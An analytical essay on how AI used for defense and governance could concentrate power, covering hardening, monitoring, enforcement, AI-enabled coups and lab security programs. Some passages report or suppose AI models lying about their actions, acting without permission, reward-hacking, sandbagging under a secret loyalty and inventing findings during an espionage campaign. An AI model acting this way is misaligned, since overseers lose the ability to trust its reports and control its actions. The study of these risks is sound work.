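# Power concentration when leading AI labs or governments use early aligned AI for defense and governance

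## What does it mean to use early trustworthy AI for defense and governance?

Several plans for a safe transition to very powerful AI give part of the work to AI itself. A developer first builds AI systems it can rely on, then uses them for further research and also to find vulnerabilities in the world's software, detect and help stop dangerous AI projects elsewhere, and advise the people in charge. Some supporters of these plans, like their critics, worry that whoever controls the systems could gain a great deal of power over everyone else and become very hard to remove, even if the systems did exactly what they were told.

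The plans are meant for situations like this one. An AI company has tested a new system for months. The system isn't better than people at everything, but the company trusts it with important work, which makes it an example of early trustworthy AI. Two competitors will have something comparable in about a year, and one of them is careless about safety. The company has a limited number of computer chips, so using the system for one job leaves less computing time for others. One obvious job is alignment research (research on how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend), since the company will want its next, more powerful system to be safe too. But alignment research does little about the careless competitor. If that competitor releases a dangerous system next year, the company's own good conduct may not protect anyone. So the company, or a government if it owns the system,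 has to decide what else the system should do in the meantime.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points to Holden Karnofsky's 2022 discussion of "inaction risk", the risk that someone less careful causes a catastrophe while a careful developer holds back. The opposite danger is that the careful developer's own system turns out to be unsafe. A developer that takes both seriously would move slowly until it trusted a system, then quickly use it to reduce the danger from everyone else. If this succeeded, the main remaining danger would come from people who misuse AI systems that obey them.

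### The proposed uses

In Carlsmith's simple model of AI safety, each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, which runs up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. Things go well as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Safety progress widens the range. The developer uses risk evaluation to find where the range ends, and capability restraint, the ability to hold off from building something, to avoid going past that point. Carlsmith argues in "AI for AI safety" (2025) that we should try extremely hard to use future AI labor to improve all three, and that alignment research is only one way to do so.

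The most modest proposal is hardening, or making the world more difficult to attack. An AI system could find and fix flaws in the code that runs a hospital network or a power grid before an attacker finds them. In biology, it could screen orders for manufactured DNA or help design a vaccine against a new pathogen. Biology is probably the harder case, because someone still has to produce the vaccine and get it to people. The term "defensive AI" describes only how a system is meant to be used. Even one built for hardening could help an attacker find flaws to exploit.

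AI could also help with monitoring and verification. For example, a system could compare satellite images, electricity records and chip sales to find an undeclared data center. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith regards computing power as a promising target for monitoring. A few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, dominate the supply chain for the most advanced chips, and the largest data centers need a lot of electricity. Research on better algorithms is much harder to see from outside.

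Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused and a secret project continued with a tenth of its computing power, the project would catch up after a little over three halvings, or a little over two years. With a hundredth of the computing power, it would need about four and a half years. Progress might well slow during a pause, as Carlsmith expects, though AI systems that do research could speed it up. To be highly confident that no such project existed anywhere, a government would need a surveillance apparatus that he describes as "extremely scary in itself". Some people hope to reduce the intrusion with AI verifiers, systems that inspect private data and report only whether someone broke an agreed rule.

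The plans also include enforcement, since monitoring achieves little if violators face no consequences. A country that refuses inspections might lose access to advanced chips or to the leading developer's AI products. A more severe response would be a cyberattack or military strike on the offending data center. Carlsmith thinks that even a friendly agreement may need to be backed by the threat of such attacks, in case a member expels the inspectors. He even suggests that the parties might deliberately build their approved data centers in places that are easy to attack. AI could help with enforcement at every level, from tracing smuggled chips to planning a strike.

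The remaining use is strategic advice. The company in the example might ask its system which merger terms a competitor would accept, or which threat deserves attention next year. A president might ask how a rival government would react to a proposed treaty. Advice can influence every other decision, including how to use the other AI systems, although it seems like the least dangerous use because the system only makes recommendations.

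It is unclear how much AI labor would help with all this. Carlsmith notes that if governments could already halt dangerous AI development and mainly lack the political will, more AI labor may not change much. This objection applies less to hardening, since a company can fix software without a treaty.

### Aligned to whom?

An aligned AI, in the narrow sense, reliably does what its controller intends. The controller is the person or body whose instructions the system follows when instructions conflict. The controller's intentions need not be good for anyone else. An aligned system will repair a hospital's network if its controller tells it to, but it will also competently and secretly search an opposition party's computers, unless its developer has built it to refuse such orders. Successful alignment removes the danger that the system will pursue a goal of its own, but the controller could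 still use it to harm others.

Powerful people have always had mixed motives, but there have also been limits on their power. In a footnote about proposals to enhance human abilities, Carlsmith suggests that our comfort with human motives owes a lot to the limits that society places on what any individual can do. He sees no historical pattern of people routinely turning down a good chance to take over. His point concerns enhanced humans, but it seems to apply also to an ordinary human with a very capable and obedient AI workforce. Such a person might have options that no one has had before, whether through surveillance, force or other people's dependence on the systems. Carlsmith also observes that humans, however nice they may be, aren't especially docile. Some of a ruler's human officers may refuse his orders, which a perfectly obedient AI system would never do.

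Many plans for early trustworthy AI set this issue aside by assuming that the leading developer means well. The assumption is sensible for studying what a well-meaning developer could accomplish, but it can't reassure anyone who doubts it. The people most affected, such as citizens of other countries, often won't be able to check whether it is true.

Not every concentration of power is alarming. A company that sells most of the world's AI services might be enormously rich and might overcharge its customers, but a court can still fine it, a legislature can break it up, and customers can leave if someone offers a better product. We can call this ordinary concentration. Power is unchecked when outsiders can no longer constrain its holder, either because the holder can ignore them or because they depend on the holder too much to try. The size of a fortune or a market share is a poor guide to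 whether power is unchecked.

Carlsmith compares AI regulation to the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. The agency can ground an unsafe plane, but it doesn't build planes or require that only one company build them. A domestic AI regulator could likewise review each company's safety case without owning a powerful system itself. This separation is much harder between rival states, because they have no neutral third party that both sides would trust with their secrets. The body that decides who may build powerful AI might then also have the most powerful AI, as well as an army. Carlsmith supports restraint, but this concentration of power is his most salient concern about how restraint could do more harm than good. He extends the concern to arrangements in which a democratic country or coalition has military dominance.

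### What a lead can buy

A developer or country that is well ahead can slow down and use the extra time for safety work, staying cautious until others catch up. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead." The leader can do this without a treaty or anyone's permission, but a six-month lead provides at most six months of extra time.

Leads also matter because a rival might otherwise build superintelligence first. Carlsmith gives a toy example with two countries and made-up numbers. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the world order. If you expect the rival to rush whatever you do, you have good reason to rush too, since you get a lower risk and an outcome you prefer. But suppose the risk falls to 10%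 if neither country rushes. Against a rival that won't rush unless you do, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a friendlier world order may not be worth that. The argument for getting ahead therefore depends heavily on what you believe the other side will do, and Carlsmith warns that this belief can be self-fulfilling.

The most extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The holder could stop every careless AI project on Earth, including those it could not reach with a small lead. Stopping nearly all of them may be necessary if attacking turns out to take far fewer resources than defending, so that a single dangerous system could do catastrophic damage in a world full of safe ones. It's difficult to see who else would do this. But rivals would also be unable to resist the holder's unjust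 orders.

A leader that uses its lead for safety work gives up that lead, while one that enforces rules on everyone else has to keep it, perhaps for a long time. Carlsmith therefore worries less about using a lead for safety work, though he adds that racing to get the lead in the first place can concentrate power by itself. On the other hand, he says, unrestrained development could put great power into a few hands with no safety benefit, and a slower pace might give societies time to adapt their checks and balances.

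Rivals may act before they know how the leader intends to use its AI. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will fear for their survival if one of them alone approaches superintelligence, and will attack its data centers with cyber weapons or even missiles. If the forecast is right, a lead intended to improve safety could provoke a war before it had any benefit.

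### Can anyone trust the systems yet?

Everything above assumes that trustworthy systems exist, but new evidence in late 2026 counted against treating that assumption as settled.

In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. In an interview published by Mint (*OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more capable than its predecessor but worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Both faults would be serious in the uses described above, because a monitoring system has to report its own actions truthfully and an enforcement system has to stay within its orders.

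The UK's AI Security Institute had found related behavior in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of test runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected the results. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed system would behave this way.

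The episode can be read more hopefully, since OpenAI's tests caught the problem and the company gave up a planned release because of it. Jain also described a real trade-off, in which a model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up too easily on difficult tasks. The next model may strike a better balance. But OpenAI had written in an earlier report, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

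Paul Christiano went further in his three Hinton Lectures, which he and Wiblin published with an introduction. Christiano helped invent one of the standard methods for training AI models on human feedback, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance at about 50%. His reason is that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat or lie to get them, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He said the estimate is a subjective opinion with no quantitative model behind it. In a takeover of this kind, no person or group would control the AI.

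Christiano also doubts whether a leader could make good use of its lead. In an interview that the newsletter thezvi summarized, he said that security at the leading companies is too weak. If one of them built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques behind it, would leak or be stolen, and a competitor would catch up.

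Even so, partial trust can be enough for some uses. The company in the example can test a software repair before installing it and undo it if something breaks, so it could reasonably use a system for this work while having some doubts about it. It can't test strategic advice in the same way, and nobody can undo a strike on a foreign data center. On the whole, the uses that give a controller the most power over others also require the most trust in the system.

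## How could control of defensive AI become lasting power?

Suppose a controller has a system it can fully trust and at first uses it only to protect people, which few would object to. This protection would turn into power that nobody can take away only if other people came to depend on the controller while it came to depend less on them. The controller would also need a lead that rivals couldn't close, or some way of holding them back. We can call this process entrenchment, in which those who hold power make it very hard for anyone to remove or check them.

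The controller may not have planned any of this. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think the most plausible cases start with someone who wants much less power. That person might sincerely believe holding back would lead to catastrophe.

### Depending on the protector

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares defensive AI to police cars, which officers need because criminals have cars too. She expects the need for defensive AI to spread from software repair, where it already exists, to many other fields. Auditors may need AI to spot very fast fraud. If small drones could hunt down anyone in the world, governments might need AI surveillance and police drones to prevent assassinations.

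This isn't very alarming as long as several companies sell equally good protection. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, so a ministry that distrusts one supplier can switch. But if one company pulled far ahead, its competitors' systems and every ordinary institution might be useless against it. We might then, in Cotra's words, have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

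The company could benefit without attacking or even threatening anyone. If a regulator wanted to fine it, or a court ordered it to open its records, officials might decide that enforcement isn't worth the risk, because the police and the army would be defenseless without its product. Cotra also worries that the company's AI could run much of the government while being loyal to the chief executive, much as if foreign double agents ran it. Or the company could refuse to sell its best system to anybody and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. She thinks how likely this is depends on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research. To guard against these risks, she would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

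### Doing without people

Dependence gives the controller influence over outsiders. To use force or run a country, it would still need soldiers, police officers and officials, and these people can refuse.

In the September 2026 essay that launched the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, Dean Ball argues that political and military power has depended on human labor. Ball leads the team but was giving only his own views. A ruler needs soldiers and police to use force, a bureaucracy to organize them, and taxes on other people's work to pay them. Rulers therefore need many people to cooperate and have to offer them something in return. Ball thinks AI could end the need for this cooperation. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, software could do most of the bureaucracy's work, and the state could fund itself from the output of data centers. People might still vote for their representatives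 but have very little influence. Ball also fears a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions, so he doesn't conclude that power should be as decentralized as possible.

History supports the argument only in part. Many rulers have done terrible things with a willing army, so the need for cooperation doesn't guarantee decent government. But it limits how many people a ruler can safely alienate. Tom Davidson, the report's first author, gave Daniel Filan an example in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. After a military coup in Ghana, dissatisfaction spread so widely through society that the country returned to a more democratic government. The new rulers had needed other people to keep the country working, and Davidson thinks sufficiently capable AI might have let them replace those people.

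AI could also make the coup itself easier. In the same interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Each soldier therefore tries to guess what the others will do, and the plotters capture a radio station so they can announce they have already won. A tenth of the army can succeed if the rest are unsure enough to hold back. Davidson applies this to automated forces. If 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotter, they would be enough as long as the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

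American soldiers are a serious obstacle to such a plot today. As Davidson told Filan, they are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect their colleagues to be too. Robots would have whatever loyalties their developers gave them, and Davidson thinks current law might allow developers to program them simply to follow the president's instructions.

### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. All three depend on AI much more capable than today's, and each could arise from a project that most people would consider defensive.

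AI systems have singular loyalty if they obey one leader or a small group, even when that means breaking the law. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that buys robot soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders, although perhaps no one was planning a coup. More time would help, but it might not solve the problem, because different authorities may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and the head of state could give the robots false information about recent events.

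A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. In one hypothetical case, a company supplies a government with AI that repairs flaws in the government's computers. The system does this well, so the government buys its successors for other work, some of it military. Meanwhile, the company's chief executive has secretly told his research systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation makes the next one loyal to him too.

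According to Davidson and colleagues, this would be very difficult today. Researchers have trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. The training also takes a lot of technical work, so a chief executive would need help from engineers, who might object. If AI systems did the engineering, he wouldn't need the engineers. Outside auditors might also have much weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, although better detection tools could partly make up for this.

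Exclusive access is harder to object to, because it often starts as a sensible precaution. A system that finds software flaws is also useful to attackers, so a company may keep it from the public and perhaps from most of its own employees. But the chief executive may demand unrestricted use, and a president may do the same, citing national security. If AI also replaces the company's researchers, hardly anyone else has a reason to use the best systems. A handful of people could then have far more capable AI than the public knows about. This would be dangerous even if the army and the civil service never used AI.

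Each of these conditions makes the others more likely. A chief executive whose research systems obey only him can order them to build secretly loyal AI. A president with exclusive use of a very good AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army and which existing systems would support him. Secretly loyal systems could deliberately do worse work for everyone except the person they were loyal to, so that he had the best AI even though others appeared to have the same.

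### How a small lead could grow

All this is more dangerous if one company or country is far ahead in AI. The leaders aren't far ahead now, but the gap could widen quickly if AI sped up AI research.

In a hypothetical example, two companies do research at the same pace, and the leader is three months ahead. On January 1, the leader finishes an AI system that makes its research ten times as fast. The follower finishes an equivalent system on April 1. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. The follower is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in progress has grown from three months of research at the old pace to 30.

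Even a large lead can disappear within months if the leader stops improving. If both companies now work at ten times the old pace, the gap stays at 30 months' worth of progress, and it grows if newer systems speed up the leader further. But if the leader hits an obstacle in April and stops improving, the follower catches up in another three months, by July.

People who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster, would not find these numbers absurd. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading company's competitors are three to nine months behind it. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates, or about nine times the normal pace. They compare the resulting gap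 to the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

The acceleration measured by September 2026 was much smaller. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep getting faster without more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. From past data, they estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. They also assume that a given percentage increase in research effort raises efficiency by the same percentage. Progress would therefore sustain itself only if each 0.065-point gain made AI research at least 1% more productive, which is about 15% per point.

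Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when the evidence for any benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the actual gain per point may be lower, but they also think it is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

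These results are evidence against an imminent runaway process, but a lead can grow without one. If AI only doubled the leader's pace in the illustration, the gap would grow from three months' worth of progress to six. That would be commercially valuable, but probably not enough to make everyone else's defenses useless. Better measurements would help a great deal. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that current evaluations don't establish how an improvement in AI's research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

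Progress may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in narrow fields where a computer can easily check the answer, such as software and mathematics. Finding software flaws seems to partly fit this description, but understanding a foreign government doesn't. A company might therefore become indispensable for cyber defense while its political advice was still mediocre.

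### Holding challengers back

A leader that expects rivals to catch up has a reason to stop them. It could buy more of the available chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their training runs, as Davidson and colleagues suggest. Defensive AI would make some of this easier to do and to justify. A monitoring system that can find unsafe secret projects can also find safe ones. If the leader also decides which projects are dangerous, it can shut down competitors in the name of safety. Some of those projects might really be dangerous, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether the leader was protecting them or its own position.

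Control of defensive AI could become lasting power without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional company called Apex whose AI learns to do AI research as well as people can. Chinese competitors are close behind, so the US government puts all American AI development under a single council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. Some years later, the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a competitor. The council's economic models predict that this would let China overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. The models are subtly furthering Apex's interests, but less advanced AI can't detect this.

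The story assumes a secret loyalty that works almost perfectly, so it is a poor guide to how likely such an outcome is. Its beginning seems realistic, though. A government that feared a foreign rival might well merge its AI projects, and Davidson and colleagues warn that it would then depend on one supplier, with no comparably skilled competitor to check that supplier's work.

Rulers also lose power when they die or their allies turn on them. AI might remove even these limits. A ruler who seized power with human help could later replace the helpers with AI, and could leave behind AI systems that keep pursuing his goals. Davidson and colleagues therefore think such a regime might last indefinitely. This prediction is much more speculative than the claim that a government might come to depend on one supplier.

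### What could prevent it?

One obstacle is manufacturing the robots that would replace soldiers, because factories don't improve as fast as software. In the illustration, the leader has far better AI in April than in January and almost no additional weapons. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress in AI software could be especially rapid because it wouldn't have to wait for manufacturing. A leader could also take over existing machines. Davidson and colleagues mention hacking a military's autonomous weapons and note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

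I find this only partly convincing as a reply.

A sudden seizure of power by force looks difficult while most soldiers are human, because a plotter would have few military robots to hack. But a government could still become dependent on AI for cyber defense and strategic advice, which don't require robots. A leader in AI research might also gain its advantage years before it could replace human soldiers, and it would have to keep that advantage until then.

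Rivals may also copy the leader. Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, imagines that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor could then take the lead by using GPT-8 to train GPT-9, without having paid to develop the earlier models. But OpenAI could forbid GPT-8 to help competitors, or not release it. Companies already use their models internally for months before release, and in the illustration a three-month delay is worth 30 months of progress.

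Whitfill's objection is strongest against a company that needs the income from selling its best model. It is weaker against a government project, or a company that withholds a model because it is dangerous. This is a problem for supporters of defensive AI, because keeping a model secret for good safety reasons also protects the leader's position. But if Christiano is right that leading companies have poor security, a competitor could steal the withheld model.

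Institutions would also resist. 80,000 Hours expects today's powerful people to fight hard to keep their power, and notes that having very good AI doesn't automatically put anyone in charge of an institution. Cunningham and colleagues think political opposition could stop a technically possible acceleration. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects.

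But courts and legislatures are slow, and Cunningham and colleagues also warn that rapid change could temporarily increase political leaders' power, which they could use to capture institutions. In Davidson's reading of history, mature democracies have been very good at avoiding military coups but less good at stopping elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela.

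A controller is easiest to stop early, while it still depends on other people. A legislature's order to shut down a data center can work while human engineers run the power station and human police officers will enforce the order, but it may achieve nothing once the controller's AI has taken over both jobs. At the early stage, however, the controller's systems may have done nothing except protect people, and many voters will see no reason to interfere.

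## What happens when AI companies act as security agencies?

Anthropic and OpenAI already do a lot of security work. They monitor how customers use their systems, try to identify which government is behind an attack, block the attackers and warn the victims. During 2026 they have also decided who may use their strongest tools for finding and exploiting software flaws. People usually expect an intelligence service or police force to do this work and to answer to a court or legislature for it.

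Much of the work is routine. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated checks and its own investigations to find and ban 832 accounts that broke its rules on cyber activity. It publishes detailed reports on only a few cases, one of which drew far more attention than the rest.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its tool for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which Anthropic called GTG-1002, was using the tool to try to break into the computers of about 30 organizations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions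 succeeded.

The human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, and a person approved the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tested where they worked, searched databases and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. A person then decided what to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

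This figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't publish a method. In one of its examples, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that took Claude one to four hours. In another, the person spent 5 to 20 minutes and Claude two to six hours. Measured by time, people did only about 4% of the work in these examples. But they also picked the victims and built the software that directed Claude, so their share of the important work was surely larger.

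Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and shared what it learned with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its detection of similar attacks. Its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyze the data, so they presumably also had to watch for invented findings.

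Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. Anthropic didn't name the victims or explain why it blamed the Chinese state. It also published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same group. Several security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticized this omission. Some also doubted that the attack was very new, because the group mostly used well-known open-source tools. Anthropic had acknowledged that the group relied on such tools, but thought the way AI coordinated them was new.

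The critics didn't establish that Anthropic had invented or exaggerated the campaign. But Anthropic sells AI for cyber defense and, in its report, urged security teams to adopt such AI, so readers have reason to want independent evidence.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which appeared the following September, partly answers the criticism. It includes technical traces for many cases. In one, Russian-speaking operators used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic linked them to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that other investigators had already connected to the Russian state. In July, Microsoft had published its own account of one of their methods, which exploited hotel Wi-Fi, so two companies with different information had seen parts of the same activity.

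### Why the companies are well placed to do this

An AI company can often see misuse before anyone else because the misuse happens on its own computers. Governments and United Nations panels have usually learned about secret weapons programs by studying recovered hardware and public sources. In 2026, Anthropic discovered a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed, which gave Anthropic much more information, much sooner, than an inspector would have got from the wreckage.

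The company can also act quickly, because it can close an account without asking a foreign police force for help. This matters when the attacker, the victims and the computers are all in different countries. Companies can also warn one another. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to someone in Kenya producing political posts disguised as the views of ordinary citizens.

But closing an account doesn't undo what the user has already built. A consultant apparently working for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic banned him, but this didn't stop the surveillance because the system runs on local computers with other AI models. The group in Yemen had also built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

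Anthropic also does not always act in time. In one Chinese case, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control before Anthropic closed the accounts. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had worked unevenly. Even so, the users would probably have got much more help from Claude if Anthropic had waited for a government to discover these cases and order it to act. This is a strong argument for letting companies police their own services, at least until someone else can do it as quickly.

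### Choosing who gets the strongest tools

A ban comes after some of the harm has been done. A company can instead restrict a release to try to keep its models' most dangerous capabilities from attackers while defenders use them to repair their software.

Anthropic took on a security role in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, to selected organizations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free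 use.

By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then announced about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and maintained software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the new members included Samsung and NATO.

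It makes sense to start with software that many people use, because even a small hospital outside the program benefits when its supplier fixes a flaw, provided it installs the fix promptly. But criminals also study new fixes and race to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. A hospital that delays may be in more danger than before, at least for a few days.

The program also left out nearly everyone who might have used it. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers will probably need such tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 members. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, looked for a public way to apply and found documentation stating that access was by invitation only. A small security company competing with CrowdStrike could do little about this. Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the disadvantage might not last, but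 defenders would have just as little time to prepare.

OpenAI accepts applications for its Daybreak program. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) announced two tiers. Most defenders would join Daybreak Blue, which offered general-purpose models with fewer restrictions. Daybreak Red offered specialized models for more dangerous work, such as attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses.

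OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack. The specialized model GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through the Red tier, completed 95% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and only slightly more, 2%, with the Blue tier.

Under its rules for Daybreak as of late November, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee admission. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. That restriction seriously limits independent researchers, who may have the necessary skill but no company behind them.

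OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of the company's own safety framework, making it the first OpenAI model at that level. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first limited the model's advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

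In November, OpenAI released an even more specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected members of Red. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the early users. Both were also launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI is also funding a $1 billion program to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, which should help an underfunded water company more than it helps an independent researcher.

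Some researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse off than criminals, who can download an open model and remove its safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The complaint has some merit, but how much depends on how good the open models are. If they are much weaker than Astra, giving many more people full access to Astra might help attackers more than defenders. OpenAI has the best information about this, but it also has a commercial interest. Fortune reports that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. An outsider who can't see the list of members has little chance of telling whether OpenAI rejected an applicant for safety or commercial reasons.

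### Compared with a public agency

Unlike a security agency, Anthropic can't arrest anyone, and its usual penalty is to stop serving a customer. That penalty is mild while the customer can switch to another company's AI. It would be much harsher if, as Cotra fears, a single company's AI became necessary for everyone's defense.

An American police officer generally needs a warrant to read someone's private messages. But the Constitution restricts searches by the government, so a company can inspect activity on its own service under terms its customers have accepted. Anthropic objected that the Malian system compiled files on people without requiring valid legal process, yet Anthropic needed no warrant to examine the consultant's work on Claude. An important difference is that the consultant chose to use Claude, while the owners of 25 million SIM cards didn't choose to be monitored. But a company's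 findings can end up with the government, which might have needed a judge's permission to obtain them directly.

Appeals are also weaker. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak describe an application and a review, but no independent body that a rejected applicant could appeal to. If the system wrongly blocks defensive work, the user can contact customer support, which is adequate for a minor inconvenience but may not be for a hospital in the middle of an attack.

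AI companies disclose more than one might expect. Intelligence agencies seldom explain how they caught a foreign spy, whereas Anthropic has published long accounts of its cases, including failures of its safeguards. But it chooses which cases to publish and says it picks notable and novel ones, so nobody can use them to estimate how much misuse goes undetected or how many innocent customers it bans. Anthropic can also have a commercial interest in what it reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that the September report also accuses two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying Anthropic's models. The accusation may be correct, but Anthropic is investigating its own business rivals, which a public agency wouldn't normally do.

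The greatest difficulty is misuse by the company's home government. Anthropic's September report describes surveillance operations by commercial vendors and from China, Iran and West Africa, and weapons projects in China, Russia and Yemen. The United States is on neither list. American agencies may not have misused Claude in these ways, or they may have used other systems or escaped detection. Anthropic would find it harder to expose an American agency than a contractor in Mali, because the US government is its customer and regulator and receives some of its warnings about other actors.

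But Anthropic has exposed an American security partner as well as America's adversaries. In the same report, it links a propaganda operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation included about 300 fake social media accounts and ghostwritten testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. A company that simply followed American foreign policy might have kept quiet about it.

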